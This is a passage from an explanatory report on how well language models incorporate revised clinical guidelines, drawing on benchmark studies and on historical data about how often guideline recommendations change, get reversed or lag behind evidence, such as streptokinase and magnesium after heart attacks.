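The paper emphasises that recognition exceeded full incorporation in all 14 models. The definitions almost guarantee this, since an answer that includes every part of a revision will almost always reflect its direction. The size of the gap and the middle column are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, gave clinically incorrect advice on 8.4% of revisions when supplied with the relevant passages. Larger models in the same family usually did better overall, but the gap between recognition and full incorporation barely narrowed.

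The experiment's design may explain some of the incomplete answers. The models saw passages that GPT-5 had selected, not the new recommendation itself, so they could supply any detail missing from the passages only from memory. The prompt also asked for a concise answer, and the odds of successfully incorporating a recommendation fell by about half for each standard deviation increase in its length. Models might have scored higher if they had had room to list every condition.

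A similar gap appears when models work from memory. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Llama 3 8B identified 79% of recommendations when a conversation contained them, about the same as GPT-5. When the models had to give the advice themselves, Llama followed the recommendation in 22% of cases and GPT-5 in 63%. Testing whether a model knows about a recommendation is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will apply it.

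### Which changes cause trouble

Qwen3-4B incorporated removals best, at 72.0% (54 of 75), and replacements worst, at 41.1% (30 of 73), even though it recognised 94.5% of the replacements. A removal only requires the model to drop something, whereas a replacement adds new conditions that the answer must include. The groups were small, and the differences across all 12 kinds of revision fell just short of statistical significance, but the difference between removals and replacements was significant even after correction for the number of comparisons.

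Outdated guidance persisted most often when the revision adjusted an existing recommendation. Qwen3-4B kept it in 10.7% of changes to strength or certainty, 10.6% of population expansions and 9.2% of population restrictions, compared with 3.0% of additions. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for the length of the texts, the similarity of their wording and the years between them. These revisions may change only a word or two, such as "may" to "should" or "adults" to "adults and adolescents", so an answer can sound up to date while still giving the old recommendation.

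The prompting experiment tested whether Qwen3-4B was giving the old recommendation too much weight. The researchers repeated all 1,709 questions with stronger instructions to prioritize updated evidence over conflicting older guidance. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share combining incompatible parts of the old and new versions fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

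The starting figures help explain this result. Only 5.9% of the original answers kept outdated content, but 41.5% were incomplete, so most of the incomplete answers must have had other faults. Common ones were a missing qualifier, the wrong strength and the wrong population. Telling a model to prefer the new text does little about a condition it left out. An instruction to go through the recommendation part by part would target that fault more directly, though the study didn't try one.

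The old recommendation may also influence the answer in a way that instructions don't remove. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used intensive-care records to study a related problem, where the evidence about a patient changes but the guideline doesn't. They gave the model the same current evidence each time and varied only the earlier risk estimate. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% shifted the model's new estimate by 26.2 percentage points, and prompting didn't make the updating reliable. ChronoEvo can't show whether old recommendations have the same effect, because none of its conditions supplies the new evidence without the old recommendation.

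If they do, this counts somewhat in favour of following the current standard, because an advisor that does so can work from one text and discard the rest. An advisor that anticipates changes has to keep the current standard separate from the version it expects. One that recommends the current standard while also reporting the expected version has to put both in the same answer, which creates more opportunities to mix them up.

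### How serious are the incomplete answers?

An answer can be incomplete without being harmful, so an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon assessed 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged that 277 recognised the revision, 156 fully incorporated it and 238 were clinically correct. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically incorrect and 83 were still acceptable.

These counts mean that only one of the 156 complete answers was clinically incorrect. Completeness is thus a strict test, but a complete answer is very likely to be safe to use. The sample deliberately included extra cases of replacements and some other kinds of change, so its proportions don't apply to the whole benchmark. Two surgeons also can't represent every specialty the guidelines cover.

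GPT-5 agreed with the physicians' final judgment of completeness in 85.3% of cases but was more lenient, grading 57.3% of the answers as complete compared with the physicians' 52.0%. This matters because GPT-5 also extracted and verified the revisions and graded the GPT-5.6 models, which come from the same developer. When the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol regrade all of Qwen3-4B's answers as a check, the gap between recognition and incorporation was 31.4 points, compared with 32.3 under GPT-5's grading. However, two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so the physicians' assessment is better evidence that the gap is real.

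### ConflictMedQA: accepting both versions

A model that accepts the new recommendation may also accept the old one. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, using a benchmark called ConflictMedQA (originally DriftMedQA). They took 195 current recommendations, mostly from HIV and diabetes guidelines, and wrote a contradictory version of each by changing a detail such as an age limit or a drug. They then used a language model to turn each recommendation, current or altered, into 11 patient scenarios. One was neutral, and the others added a social or psychological factor, such as a patient who has already diagnosed himself. Finally, they asked seven models to endorse or reject the advice in each of the 4,290 scenarios.

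GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the altered ones, so it must have endorsed both versions in at least half of the pairs. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%. The overall score is the average of the two rates, so a model that endorsed everything would get 0.50. GPT-4o had the best score, 0.65.

They also calculated a contradiction ratio, which is the share of pairs in which a model endorsed both versions, out of those in which it endorsed at least one. Ministral-8B had the lowest ratio, at 0.34, but it appeared consistent largely because it rejected most of the advice, both current and altered. It rejected 80% of the altered advice, more than any other model, and endorsed at most about 40% of the current recommendations, since its overall score can't have been higher than the third-best model's 0.60.

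The altered versions are made up, and most were probably never in any guideline. The test therefore shows that models readily agree with advice that sounds plausible but is wrong, and it can't show that they remember old standards. Wu and colleagues' published abstract reflects this, describing models as struggling to reject "incorrect recommendations" instead of the first version's "outdated recommendations".

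The researchers then tried two remedies. One was retrieval, which gave the model the two closest matches from a collection of the 195 current recommendations. These included the right one 92% of the time. Retrieval made every model tested more likely to endorse current advice. But it made two small models worse at rejecting altered advice, and their contradiction ratios rose from 0.34 to 0.40 for Ministral-8B and from 0.45 to 0.70 for Llama 3 8B. Wu and colleagues suggest that a retrieved text may encourage a model to agree with flawed advice if the detail that invalidates it doesn't stand out. For example, a scenario that proposes treatment for "adults under 70" looks much like a guideline for "adults under 60".

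The other remedy was preference training, which adjusts a model to favour one of two given answers. Here it trained models to endorse the current version rather than the altered one. Preference training alone reduced Llama 3 8B's ratio only to 0.43. Combined with retrieval, it reduced the ratio to 0.26 for Llama 3 8B and 0.10 for Ministral-8B.

These results provide little evidence about future revisions, because the researchers trained the models until they got all 195 pairs right and then tested them on scenarios made from the same pairs. A developer who relied on this method would need to train the model again whenever a guideline changed, but could update a document collection the same day. The researchers also tried preference training on only three small models, so its effect on larger ones is unknown.

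### Checks at this step

When a revision comes out, a clinician can compare it with the old recommendation once and list what changed and what stayed the same. For lung screening, the list would have the same rows as the table above, plus the instruction on when to stop screening. Reviewers can use the list to grade the advisor's answers, and the advisor can work through it before writing its advice. The list should be based on the complete recommendation, since an excerpt may leave out a qualifier.

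Someone also has to check that the supplied text is genuine and still in force, because the model may not question it. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) found that models mostly accept medical evidence in the prompt as true, even when it is false or dangerous.

Test patients should include some whose recommendation changed between the two versions, such as the 52-year-old with 24 pack-years, and some whose recommendation stayed the same. For hepatitis B, a man with a viral load of 3,000 units per millilitre and raised liver enzymes would be a good test case, because the viral load threshold fell from 20,000 to 2,000. Where possible, each patient should test only one criterion, so that a wrong answer shows which part of the revision the model missed. If several criteria changed together, as for the 14-year-old girl, another case should test the combination.

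ConflictMedQA suggests asking separately whether the old recommendation still holds. A reviewer who asks only about the new one would score GPT-4o at 90%. Reviewers could also run the same questions with and without the old text in the prompt, which would supply the comparison missing from ChronoEvo.

Finally, the advisor should state how strong the recommendation is. In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) tested models from memory on all 142 USPSTF recommendations. When a simulated patient asked for advice, the best 2026 model agreed with the USPSTF in 122 of 139 cases, and most disagreements across the study arose because models avoided a definite answer. When they asked for the USPSTF grade, the best model got 134 of 142 right. The advisor should also name the grading system. A grade of B from the USPSTF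 means that a service has at least a moderate net benefit, with moderate or high certainty, whereas the B that Veauthier and Miller gave to preventive antibiotics describes only the evidence.

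## Estimating how likely a recommendation is to change

A sensible way to estimate how likely a recommendation is to change is to start with the base rate, which is how often similar recommendations changed over a similar period in the past. Without a base rate, a single striking trial can make a revision seem much more likely than it is. Forecasts also need to be more accurate than predictions based on the base rate alone. If 5% of comparable recommendations change within 18 months, an advisor that reads no trials and always predicts "no change" will be right 95% of the time.

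### Strong recommendations in cardiology

The most useful figures come from American heart guidelines. Mark Neuman of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues took 619 recommendations from 11 guidelines and looked for each in the guideline's next version. All 619 were Class I, the strongest grade, meaning doctors should give the treatment or perform the procedure. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014), the next version kept 495 recommendations (80.0%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%).

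Hardly any of these changes were reversals. Medical Xpress (2014) divides the 57 into 8.9% downgraded and 0.3% reversed, which would be 55 recommendations and two. For a strong recommendation, then, the chance that the next version would advise the opposite was about one in 300. (Neuman's team followed the text of guidelines. Medical reversals, in which trials overturn an established practice, are a separate count.)

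Some summaries of the study get the figures wrong. For example, NEJM's post *Poor Retention of Guideline Recommendations* (2014) reports that 20% of recommendations were missing from the next version of the guideline and that panels weakened or reversed 9.2%. A reader would add the two and conclude that 29% changed, but the 20% already includes the 9.2%. A model that learned about the study from this post could easily repeat the mistake.

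Whether a recommendation lasted depended on the evidence behind it, which the researchers could establish for 448 of the 619. The next version kept 90.5% of recommendations supported by several randomised trials, 81.0% of those supported by one trial or by observational data, and 73.7% of those supported only by opinion. After the researchers accounted for differences between guidelines, the odds of losing a recommendation were 3.14 times as high for those supported only by opinion (95% confidence interval 1.69 to 5.85) and 3.49 times as high for those supported by one trial or observational data (1.45 to 8.41) as for those supported by several trials.

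An odds ratio of about three compares odds, which are the chance of losing a recommendation divided by the chance of keeping it, so it doesn't mean that the chance tripled. The raw chance of loss was 26.3% for recommendations based on opinion and 9.5% for those based on several trials, or 2.8 times as high for opinion. The raw percentages give odds ratios of 3.4 for opinion and 2.2 for one trial or observational data, but the adjustment reverses that order. The intervals are too wide to show which of these two groups is less durable, but both change more often than recommendations based on several trials.

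That safest group is small in many areas of cardiology. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, a review of guidelines from 2013 to 2024, found that the top level of evidence supported only 3% to 9% of recommendations in the fields where such evidence was scarcest, including heart rhythm disorders and valve disease.

### Turning retention into a yearly rate

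A patient deciding about treatment may care about the next 18 months, whereas Neuman's figures cover the whole interval between two versions. To estimate the chance of change over the patient's period, we can assume the chance is the same at every moment. The share of recommendations still unchanged after T years is then s = e^(−rT), where r is the yearly rate of change, so r = −ln(s)/T. The chance of a change within t years is 1 − e^(−rt).

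The first versions of the 11 guidelines came out between 1998 and 2007, and the revised ones between 2006 and 2013. The midpoints of those ranges are seven years apart, which is a rough estimate of T. For recommendations supported by opinion, −ln(0.737) is 0.305. Dividing by seven gives a rate of about 4.4% a year, which implies a 6.3% chance of a change over 18 months.

| Evidence | Yearly rate of change | Chance of change within 18 months, at a constant rate | Chance of change if a new version is certain to appear |
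| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several randomised trials | 1.4% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| One trial or observational data | 3.0% | 4.4% | 19.0% |
| Opinion | 4.4% | 6.3% | 26.3% |
| All 619 recommendations | 3.2% | 4.7% | 20.0% |

The result isn't very sensitive to T. If T were six years, the 18-month chances would rise to 7.3% for recommendations based on opinion and 2.5% for those based on several trials. If it were nine years, they would fall to 5.0% and 1.6%. More than half of the changes were omissions, so the chance that an average strong recommendation will be downgraded or reversed within 18 months is about 2%. The chance of an outright reversal is below one in a thousand.

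The weak point of this estimate is that it assumes a constant rate of change. A guideline's text mostly stays the same until a panel publishes a new version. DuBose-Briski, Yao and colleagues report in *Evolution of the American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association* (2019) that full revisions of these guidelines are about four or more years apart, though panels can amend single recommendations sooner. If a panel published last month, its wording will probably still stand in 18 months, even where it relies on opinion. If the panel has announced a new version for next spring, the last column of the table applies, and a recommendation supported by opinion has about a one in four chance of changing. The publication schedule can therefore affect the estimate more than the grade of evidence does.

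Retention also depends heavily on the guideline. It ranged from 15.4% in one of the 11 to 94.1% in another, a far wider spread than the 17-point gap between recommendations based on opinion and those based on several trials. Chance would produce some of that spread if a few guidelines contained very few strong recommendations, but probably not all of it.

### Why panels drop or weaken a recommendation

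A panel can drop a recommendation just to shorten the document. DuBose-Briski and colleagues counted the recommendations in American heart guidelines from 2008 to 2012 and from 2013 to 2017, and the total fell from 2,713 to 1,998. Two fifths of that drop came from the guideline on one severe type of heart attack, which went from 428 recommendations to 132. A recommendation dropped for this reason may still describe good care, so an advisor shouldn't treat its absence as advice against the treatment.

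The researchers attribute the fall to the removal of recommendations with weak evidence. The number of those did fall by 504 (41%), but the number with the best evidence also fell, from 343 to 223 (35%). These are totals for each period, so they can't show what happened to any single recommendation. A panel that merges two recommendations into one also reduces the count without changing its advice. Still, the totals give little reason to think that good evidence protects a recommendation when a panel is cutting for length.

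New research seldom prompted downgrades, according to Penn Today, the news service of Neuman's university. Many may instead have come from changes in how experts interpreted existing research, though the study wasn't designed to establish why recommendations were downgraded. If they did, an advisor that monitors only new trials will miss many downgrades.

### When the evidence has overtaken the text

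Neuman's team counted changes that panels had made. Other researchers have asked whether new evidence has made a guideline obsolete, even if no one has revised it. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), Paul Shekelle and colleagues assessed 17 guidelines from that US government agency. They surveyed the original panel members, 71% of whom replied, and searched the literature up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and one could not be classified. They estimated that half of such guidelines are outdated after 5.8 years and advised reassessing them every three years.

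The rate of half in 5.8 years is much faster than the cardiology figures, mainly because it applies to whole guidelines. According to AHRQ (2002), the agency's own summary of the project, a guideline belonged in the most serious category, "withdraw", if new evidence called even one key recommendation into question or created a need for a new one. If a guideline has ten key recommendations, each with an independent 3% chance of becoming outdated in a year, the chance that at least one becomes outdated that year is 26%. A patient who asks about one treatment needs the 3% figure, and an advisor that quotes the 26% for the whole guideline will greatly overstate the risk.

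Shekelle's results also don't fit a constant rate. If guidelines became outdated at a constant rate and half were outdated after 5.8 years, a tenth would be outdated after about 11 months, but the study estimates that this took 3.6 years. The implied rate is about 3% a year for the first 3.6 years and about 27% a year from then until 5.8 years. The study covered only 17 guidelines, so these figures are imprecise, but an advisor should be more suspicious of a five-year-old guideline than a constant rate would suggest.

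Individual recommendations in four Spanish guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity, showed almost the opposite pattern. About four years after the original literature searches, researchers searched again and checked 113 recommendations. They counted a recommendation as out of date from the day a journal published the first study that could trigger an update. By that definition, 92.0% were still valid after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. The yearly rate at which recommendations went out of date fell from 8.3% in the first year to 4.4% in the fourth.

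One would expect the rate to fall if some recommendations are more durable than others, because the fragile ones go out of date first. The Spanish study measured time from the literature search rather than from publication, so if a guideline took two years to publish, about one in seven of its recommendations would already be out of date when it appeared.

Needing an update is also much less serious than being wrong. New evidence changed the direction of only one of the 25 recommendations that needed an update, which was on drug treatment for depression. The judgments about what needed updating were also unreliable, because the clinical experts and the methodologist agreed poorly on which studies could trigger an update.

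### COVID-19 guidelines under continuous review

The publisher of a living guideline searches continually for new evidence and revises individual recommendations as soon as they need it. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed all 26 of NICE's COVID-19 guidelines from March 2020 to August 2022. The guidelines contained 1,182 recommendations, with each updated version counted as a new one. The median life of a recommendation was 739 days, about two years. The paper cites an earlier analysis that put the median life of NICE's ordinary guidelines at five years.

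| Kind of recommendation | Number | Median life in days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation of services | 620 | 739 |
| Patient experience | 110 | 733 |
| Diagnosis | 146 | 368 |
| Interventions, all | 296 | 354 |
| Interventions with drugs only | 205 | 335 |
| Interventions without drugs | 80 | 775 |

The recommendations were short-lived partly because there was no body of research on treating COVID-19 in March 2020, and trial results then came out in quick succession. Recommendations on drugs, which those trials could settle, changed about twice as fast as recommendations on matters such as breathing support and rehabilitation.

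Continuous review shortens a recommendation's measured life even when the evidence changes no faster. NICE searched for new studies every week, checked ongoing trials every month, and published an update on average 29 days after deciding that one was needed. Under an ordinary guideline, a panel might not review the same evidence for years, and the recommendation would count as unchanged until it did. For part of its longer life, then, an ordinary guideline gives outdated advice. An advisor can rely on a living guideline more easily, despite its shorter life, provided the advisor looks up the text each time.

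McFarlane and colleagues also defined a change very broadly. They counted a recommendation as changed when NICE repaired a link, clarified a sentence, moved the text to another guideline or withdrew it. They classed 163 of the 954 changes as minor edits. The other 791 were "major", but that label covers both withdrawals and new analyses of the evidence that left the advice the same. These figures therefore don't show how often a doctor would have had to treat a patient differently.

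Half of the recommendations had ended after 739 days and three quarters after 781, so about a quarter ended in the six weeks between. NICE began publishing these guidelines in March 2020, which places the cluster around the spring of 2022. It probably formed because NICE withdrew whole guidelines written for the emergency at about the same time. More than half of all the recommendations concerned the organisation of services, and according to the paper, NICE commonly withdrew those.

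Assuming a constant rate would make recommendations seem to change sooner than they did. At the study's reported rate of 0.00155 changes per recommendation per day, the median life would be 448 days, but the observed median was 739. The same rate would mean that 57% of recommendations change within 18 months, but the observed share is between a quarter and a half.

### How often Cochrane reviews change their conclusions

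Guideline panels rely on systematic reviews, so a changed review can be an early sign of a changed recommendation, but most updates leave the conclusion unchanged. French, McDonald and colleagues (2005), in *Investing in updating*, compared the Cochrane reviews available in 1998 with their 2002 versions. Of the 254 reviews updated, 23 (9%) had a new conclusion, meaning that two investigators judged the substance or the interpretation to have changed. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, found a lower rate for reviews published in 2010. Of 204 updates that pooled trials on a main outcome, eight (4%) reported a changed conclusion.

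Data that Vladika and colleagues assembled in 2025 seem to contradict this. Among 1,535 questions with more than one version of the review, 512 (33%) changed verdict. But those questions had an average of 2.85 versions each, so most had more than one opportunity to change. If every update had the same chance of changing the verdict, a chance of about 20% would be enough to produce the 33%. The measure is also more sensitive, because it counts any move between the three possible verdicts. The 1,535 also leave out 12,122 reviews that nobody had updated. Including them lowers the share to under 4%, though some of those conclusions may be unchanged only because nobody has checked them yet.

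*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) examined 100 reviews, Cochrane and others, for signals that they needed updating rather than for changed conclusions. A signal could be a result that gained or lost statistical significance, an effect at least 50% larger or smaller, or new information about harm. Half the reviews had a signal within 5.5 years and 23% within two years. In 7%, it had appeared before the review was published. These rates are far higher than the share of updates that change a conclusion, since a treatment can turn out to work half as well as reviewers thought and still be worth giving.

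ChronoEvo, the newest large collection, can't be used to calculate a base rate. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* draws its revisions from 275 guideline histories but doesn't count the recommendations that stayed the same. Neuman's figures leave out entirely new recommendations because the study started from the old list. An advisor could correctly predict that every existing recommendation will survive the next revision and still miss a new one that matters to the patient.

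### Which features help to predict a change

The type of evidence behind a recommendation is a less general guide to how long it will last than the cardiology study suggests. In the COVID-19 guidelines, recommendations that relied on the committee's consensus lasted a median of 739 days, compared with 321 for those with quantitative evidence. The mix of subjects explains part of this difference, because advice on organising services rarely had trials behind it. But consensus recommendations also lasted longer among interventions alone, with a median of 354 days compared with 205 for those with quantitative evidence.

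The two findings are consistent if the chance of change depends on how settled the evidence is. When several trials agree, the next one is unlikely to change the answer. A first trial of a new drug shows that researchers are working on the question and will soon publish more. The 2007 study of reviews is consistent with this. Reviews whose trials disagreed with one another reached a warning signal at about twice the rate of the rest (hazard ratio 2.15). In a longer report on the same 100 reviews, those with more than the median of 13 trials reached it at about half the rate of the others.

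Heavy research activity is a plausible predictor for the same reason. In the Spanish sample, 18 of the 25 recommendations that needed updating had many new studies linked to them, although activity made no clear difference to how quickly recommendations went out of date. The evidence on topic is mixed. Cardiovascular reviews reached a warning signal at 2.7 times the rate of others, but neither topic nor the strength of the recommendation predicted which recommendations in the Spanish sample would need updating. That study had only 25 such cases, from four guidelines, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

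The calendar is useful in cardiology, where a new guideline version is the main opportunity for a recommendation to change, but a general rule such as "review after three years" is too crude. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) point out in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* that a fixed review date wastes work if the field changes slowly and comes too late if it changes quickly.

New trials are a poor guide to when an official text will change. Bashir and colleagues compared Cochrane reviews that had a relevant new trial within a year of publication with those that didn't. Reviews with a new trial were updated after a median of 25 months, compared with 34 for the others, but only 15 reviews had a new trial and the difference could be due to chance. Reviews whose conclusions eventually changed took 48 months to update, compared with 33 for the rest. An advisor that correctly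 predicts that a conclusion will soon change may therefore be wrong by years about the date.

New trials are more informative about whether a conclusion will change at all. French and colleagues found that the conclusion changed in 4 of 11 reviews (36%) where the main result gained or lost statistical significance, and in 10 of 108 (9%) where it didn't. They considered this of limited use because reviewers learn whether significance has changed only after finishing the update. An advisor with access to the new trial could add it to the old analysis itself, months or years earlier. But even when significance changed, reviewers kept their conclusion in seven of the 11 reviews.

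General features predict change least well over the short periods that patients usually care about. In the longer report on the 100 reviews, no feature of the original reviews significantly predicted a warning signal within two years. For an 18-month horizon, an advisor would do better to start from the base rate, adjust it for any announced revision, and adjust it further only on evidence about the particular recommendation.

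## What moving early and moving late have cost

An advisor that knows how likely a recommendation is to change must still consider what happens to patients if it acts on the change too early or too late. Medicine has a long record of both errors, but researchers have mostly counted them in separate studies that started from different lists of treatments, so nobody can compare the totals directly.

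### How often trials overturn an established practice

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, read all 2,044 original articles that the New England Journal of Medicine published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 that tested a practice already in use, 146 (40.2%) were medical reversals, 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and to later years of the New England Journal. They found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials. Of those trials, 1,373 tested new practices. The other 1,644 tested established ones, and 24% of these were reversals.

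Most of the drop from 40% to 24% probably comes from how the two papers defined established practice. Reversals made up a similar share of all the studies that tested a medical practice, new or old: 11% in Prasad and colleagues' paper and 13% in Herrera-Perez and colleagues' later one. But Prasad and colleagues classed 27% of those studies as tests of established practice, while Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed 54% that way. The latter acknowledge that their definition is broad, since it includes any practice used regularly outside a trial, even if it wasn't widespread.

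Neither percentage measures the share of all medical practices that are wrong, because researchers seldom test a practice that nobody doubts. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let them withhold insulin from children with type 1 diabetes to see whether it works. Suppose a field has 1,000 practices, of which 50 are useless. If researchers test the 100 they doubt most, and 40 of those are useless, trials will reverse 40% of the practices tested, even though only 5% of the field's practices were useless.

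Journals also select what they publish. A cancer surgeon writing for the blog Science-Based Medicine suspects that investigators send the New England Journal their most striking results, such as a new treatment that works or a common one that doesn't. In the journal's articles that Prasad and colleagues read, 77.1% of tests of new practices favoured the new practice. Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, in *Agreement between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, found 120 trials with more than 10,000 participants in a trial registry, and only 41 (34%) had a significant result on their main outcome. The two lists contain different kinds of trial, but a gap that wide suggests the journal's articles aren't a fair sample of what researchers test.

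These figures apply to practices that are already under suspicion. If a large trial of an established treatment is about to report, an advisor can reasonably start by assuming a 25% to 40% chance that the treatment will fail, far higher than the one in 300 for strong cardiology recommendations in general.

The harm from a late reversal varies widely. National stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 stroke patients that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed a clot, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events affected 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without. An advisor that followed the guideline until it changed would have caused discomfort and some injuries with no meaningful benefit.

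Each of the 396 reversed practices first had to become established, often on thin evidence, so not all the reversals are evidence for anticipating change. *The reversal of cardiology practices* (2013) reports that many of the overturned heart treatments had spread because of physiological reasoning or observational studies, which compare people who happened to get a treatment with people who didn't. An advisor eager to anticipate new standards would have been among the first to recommend these treatments.

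### When intensive care moved on one trial

Intensive care offers the best record of what happens after a promising first result. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* (Kotani, Turi and colleagues, 2023) identifies 19 single-centre trials, published in three leading journals between 1984 and 2016, in which a treatment significantly reduced deaths among critically ill adults. Other researchers followed up 16 of these with at least one trial at several centres.

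The survival benefit held up in one of the 16 cases. In 14, the later trials found no significant difference in deaths, and in the other, the treatment increased them. With so few cases, one success is compatible with a true success rate of anything up to about 30%. The successful treatment was epinephrine (adrenaline) for cardiac arrest outside hospital, and its benefit shrank in the later trial. The first trial reported a difference of 11 percentage points in deaths by hospital admission. In the later trial of 8,014 patients, 3.2% of those who received the drug were alive after 30 days, compared with 2.4% of the others.

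Chance explains much of this pattern. The single-centre trials had a median of 231 patients, and a trial that small can find a statistically significant difference in deaths only if the difference is very large. A treatment with a modest effect will reach significance mainly when chance exaggerates that effect. One of the 19 trials had 33 patients and reported mortality of 7.1% in one group and 47% in the other. Enthusiasts also tend to run the first trial, at a hospital with unusual skill in the technique. Kotani and colleagues cite a pooled study of 82 critical care trials in which the odds ratios for death in single-centre trials were, on average, 0.64 times those in multicentre trials, so treatments looked considerably better in the single-centre trials.

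Guidelines had endorsed the treatment in seven of the 16 cases. They have since withdrawn support in two and still suggest the treatment in five. Two of those five trials concern breathing support through a mask for patients with weak immune systems, so the five cover four treatments. Continuing to suggest the treatment is defensible in some of these cases. The first trial of terlipressin, a drug for bleeding in the gullet or stomach, compared it, together with a second drug, with a placebo. The later trials compared terlipressin with another drug and with a procedure to seal the veins. Finding no difference between two treatments doesn't show that either is useless. Another of the five is a policy of giving less blood to patients with such bleeding. If patients survive equally well with fewer transfusions, a hospital has good reason to keep the policy.

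In 2004 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes international guidelines, recommended early goal-directed therapy, a protocol for treating septic shock in which staff adjust fluids and drugs to reach set targets. The evidence was a trial of 263 patients in which 44% died with the protocol and 57% without it. Three later trials, with 4,201 patients in total, found no difference in deaths, but the campaign did not drop the recommendation until 2017. An economic analysis of one of those trials found that the protocol raised costs without improving outcomes. Kotani and colleagues add that the patients in the later trials were less ill, and that doctors now watch one of the protocol's targets, the oxygen level in blood returning to the heart, more closely than they did before 2001. The original result may therefore have been partly right for the hospital and patients in that first trial.

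### Clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack

The best-known example of moving late concerns streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the clot blocking an artery during a heart attack. Researchers ran 33 trials of it between 1959 and 1988. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (1992) pooled them in order of publication, recalculating the result after each one. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the odds of death were 26% lower with streptokinase (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). The next 25 trials enrolled 34,542 more patients and barely changed the estimate.

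Elliott Antman and colleagues compared such pooled results with the advice experts gave doctors in textbooks and review articles. The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* (Rennie and Chalmers, 2009) reports their finding that more than half the experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for specific patients, until 13 years after pooling could have shown that the drugs worked. The *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still described the benefit as unproven in 1987.

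Two very large trials measured how much streptokinase reduces deaths after a heart attack. *Effectiveness of intravenous thrombolytic treatment in acute myocardial infarction* (1986) reports that in the Italian GISSI trial, 10.7% of patients given the drug died within 21 days, compared with 13% of the rest. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988) reports that in ISIS-2, an international trial of 17,187 patients, 9.2% of those given streptokinase died from heart and vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 12.0% of those not given it. Withholding the drug from 1,000 suitable patients therefore led to roughly 23 to 28 more deaths. Giving it did little harm. It caused a few more serious bleeds, including some in the brain, but did not raise the total number of strokes.

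Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, argue that a careful advisor could not have known this in 1973. Retesting a pooled result after every new trial creates many chances to cross the threshold of significance by luck, so the early tests need a stricter threshold. On their assumptions, the evidence became conclusive only with the ISAM trial, which ended in 1985. GISSI and ISIS-2 had both begun before ISAM was published. Boesen and Gluud also object to pooling the older trials at all, because some compared streptokinase with heparin (a drug that prevents clots) and others with sugar solution or nothing, many lacked blinding, and the trials counted deaths over periods from three weeks to six months.

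Their calculation also has weaknesses, because they registered no protocol in advance and used a statistical method from their own unit. But the objection to the old trials, which doesn't depend on that method, makes 1973 look too early for a confident recommendation.

By 1982, a published review had pooled eight trials of streptokinase and found a 20% lower risk of death. Another review, in 1985, found 24% lower odds of death and concluded that no plausible bias could explain the result. At that point, an advisor could have told a cardiologist that streptokinase probably saves lives and that two large trials were under way. After GISSI reported in February 1986, it was clearly wrong to keep calling the drug unproven. The 13-year delay therefore includes a period when experts could reasonably disagree and a shorter one when many of them were behind the evidence. Modern panels search the literature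 systematically, and the German cancer panels usually acted much sooner after a large trial, so an advisor today has less of this kind of delay to make up.

### Magnesium, where the same method failed

Pooling small trials does not always work, which weakens the streptokinase story as an argument for moving early. In *Misleading meta-analysis*, Egger and Davey Smith (1995) compare it with the case of magnesium, which doctors also tried after heart attacks. By 1990 the combined results of seven small trials showed a substantial fall in deaths. *The role of magnesium in cardiac arrest* describes a further placebo-controlled trial, with 2,316 patients, that also found fewer deaths. In 1993 an updated analysis described magnesium as effective, safe, simple and cheap, and recommended that doctors adopt it without delay. Then ISIS-4, a trial with more than 50,000 patients, found no benefit.

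Shrier, Boivin and colleagues (2008), in *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, used this history to test what careful readers would have concluded from the evidence at each stage. They gave eight experienced reviewers the trials in chronological order, with a new pooled analysis each time, and told them to ignore what they already knew.

| Trials so far | Patients | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) | Reviewers who would recommend magnesium |
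| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 415 | 0.40 (0.19 to 0.83) | 4 of 8 |
| 5 | 597 | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.61) | 4 of 8 |
| 10 | 3,685 | 0.64 (0.52 to 0.79) | 5 of 8 |
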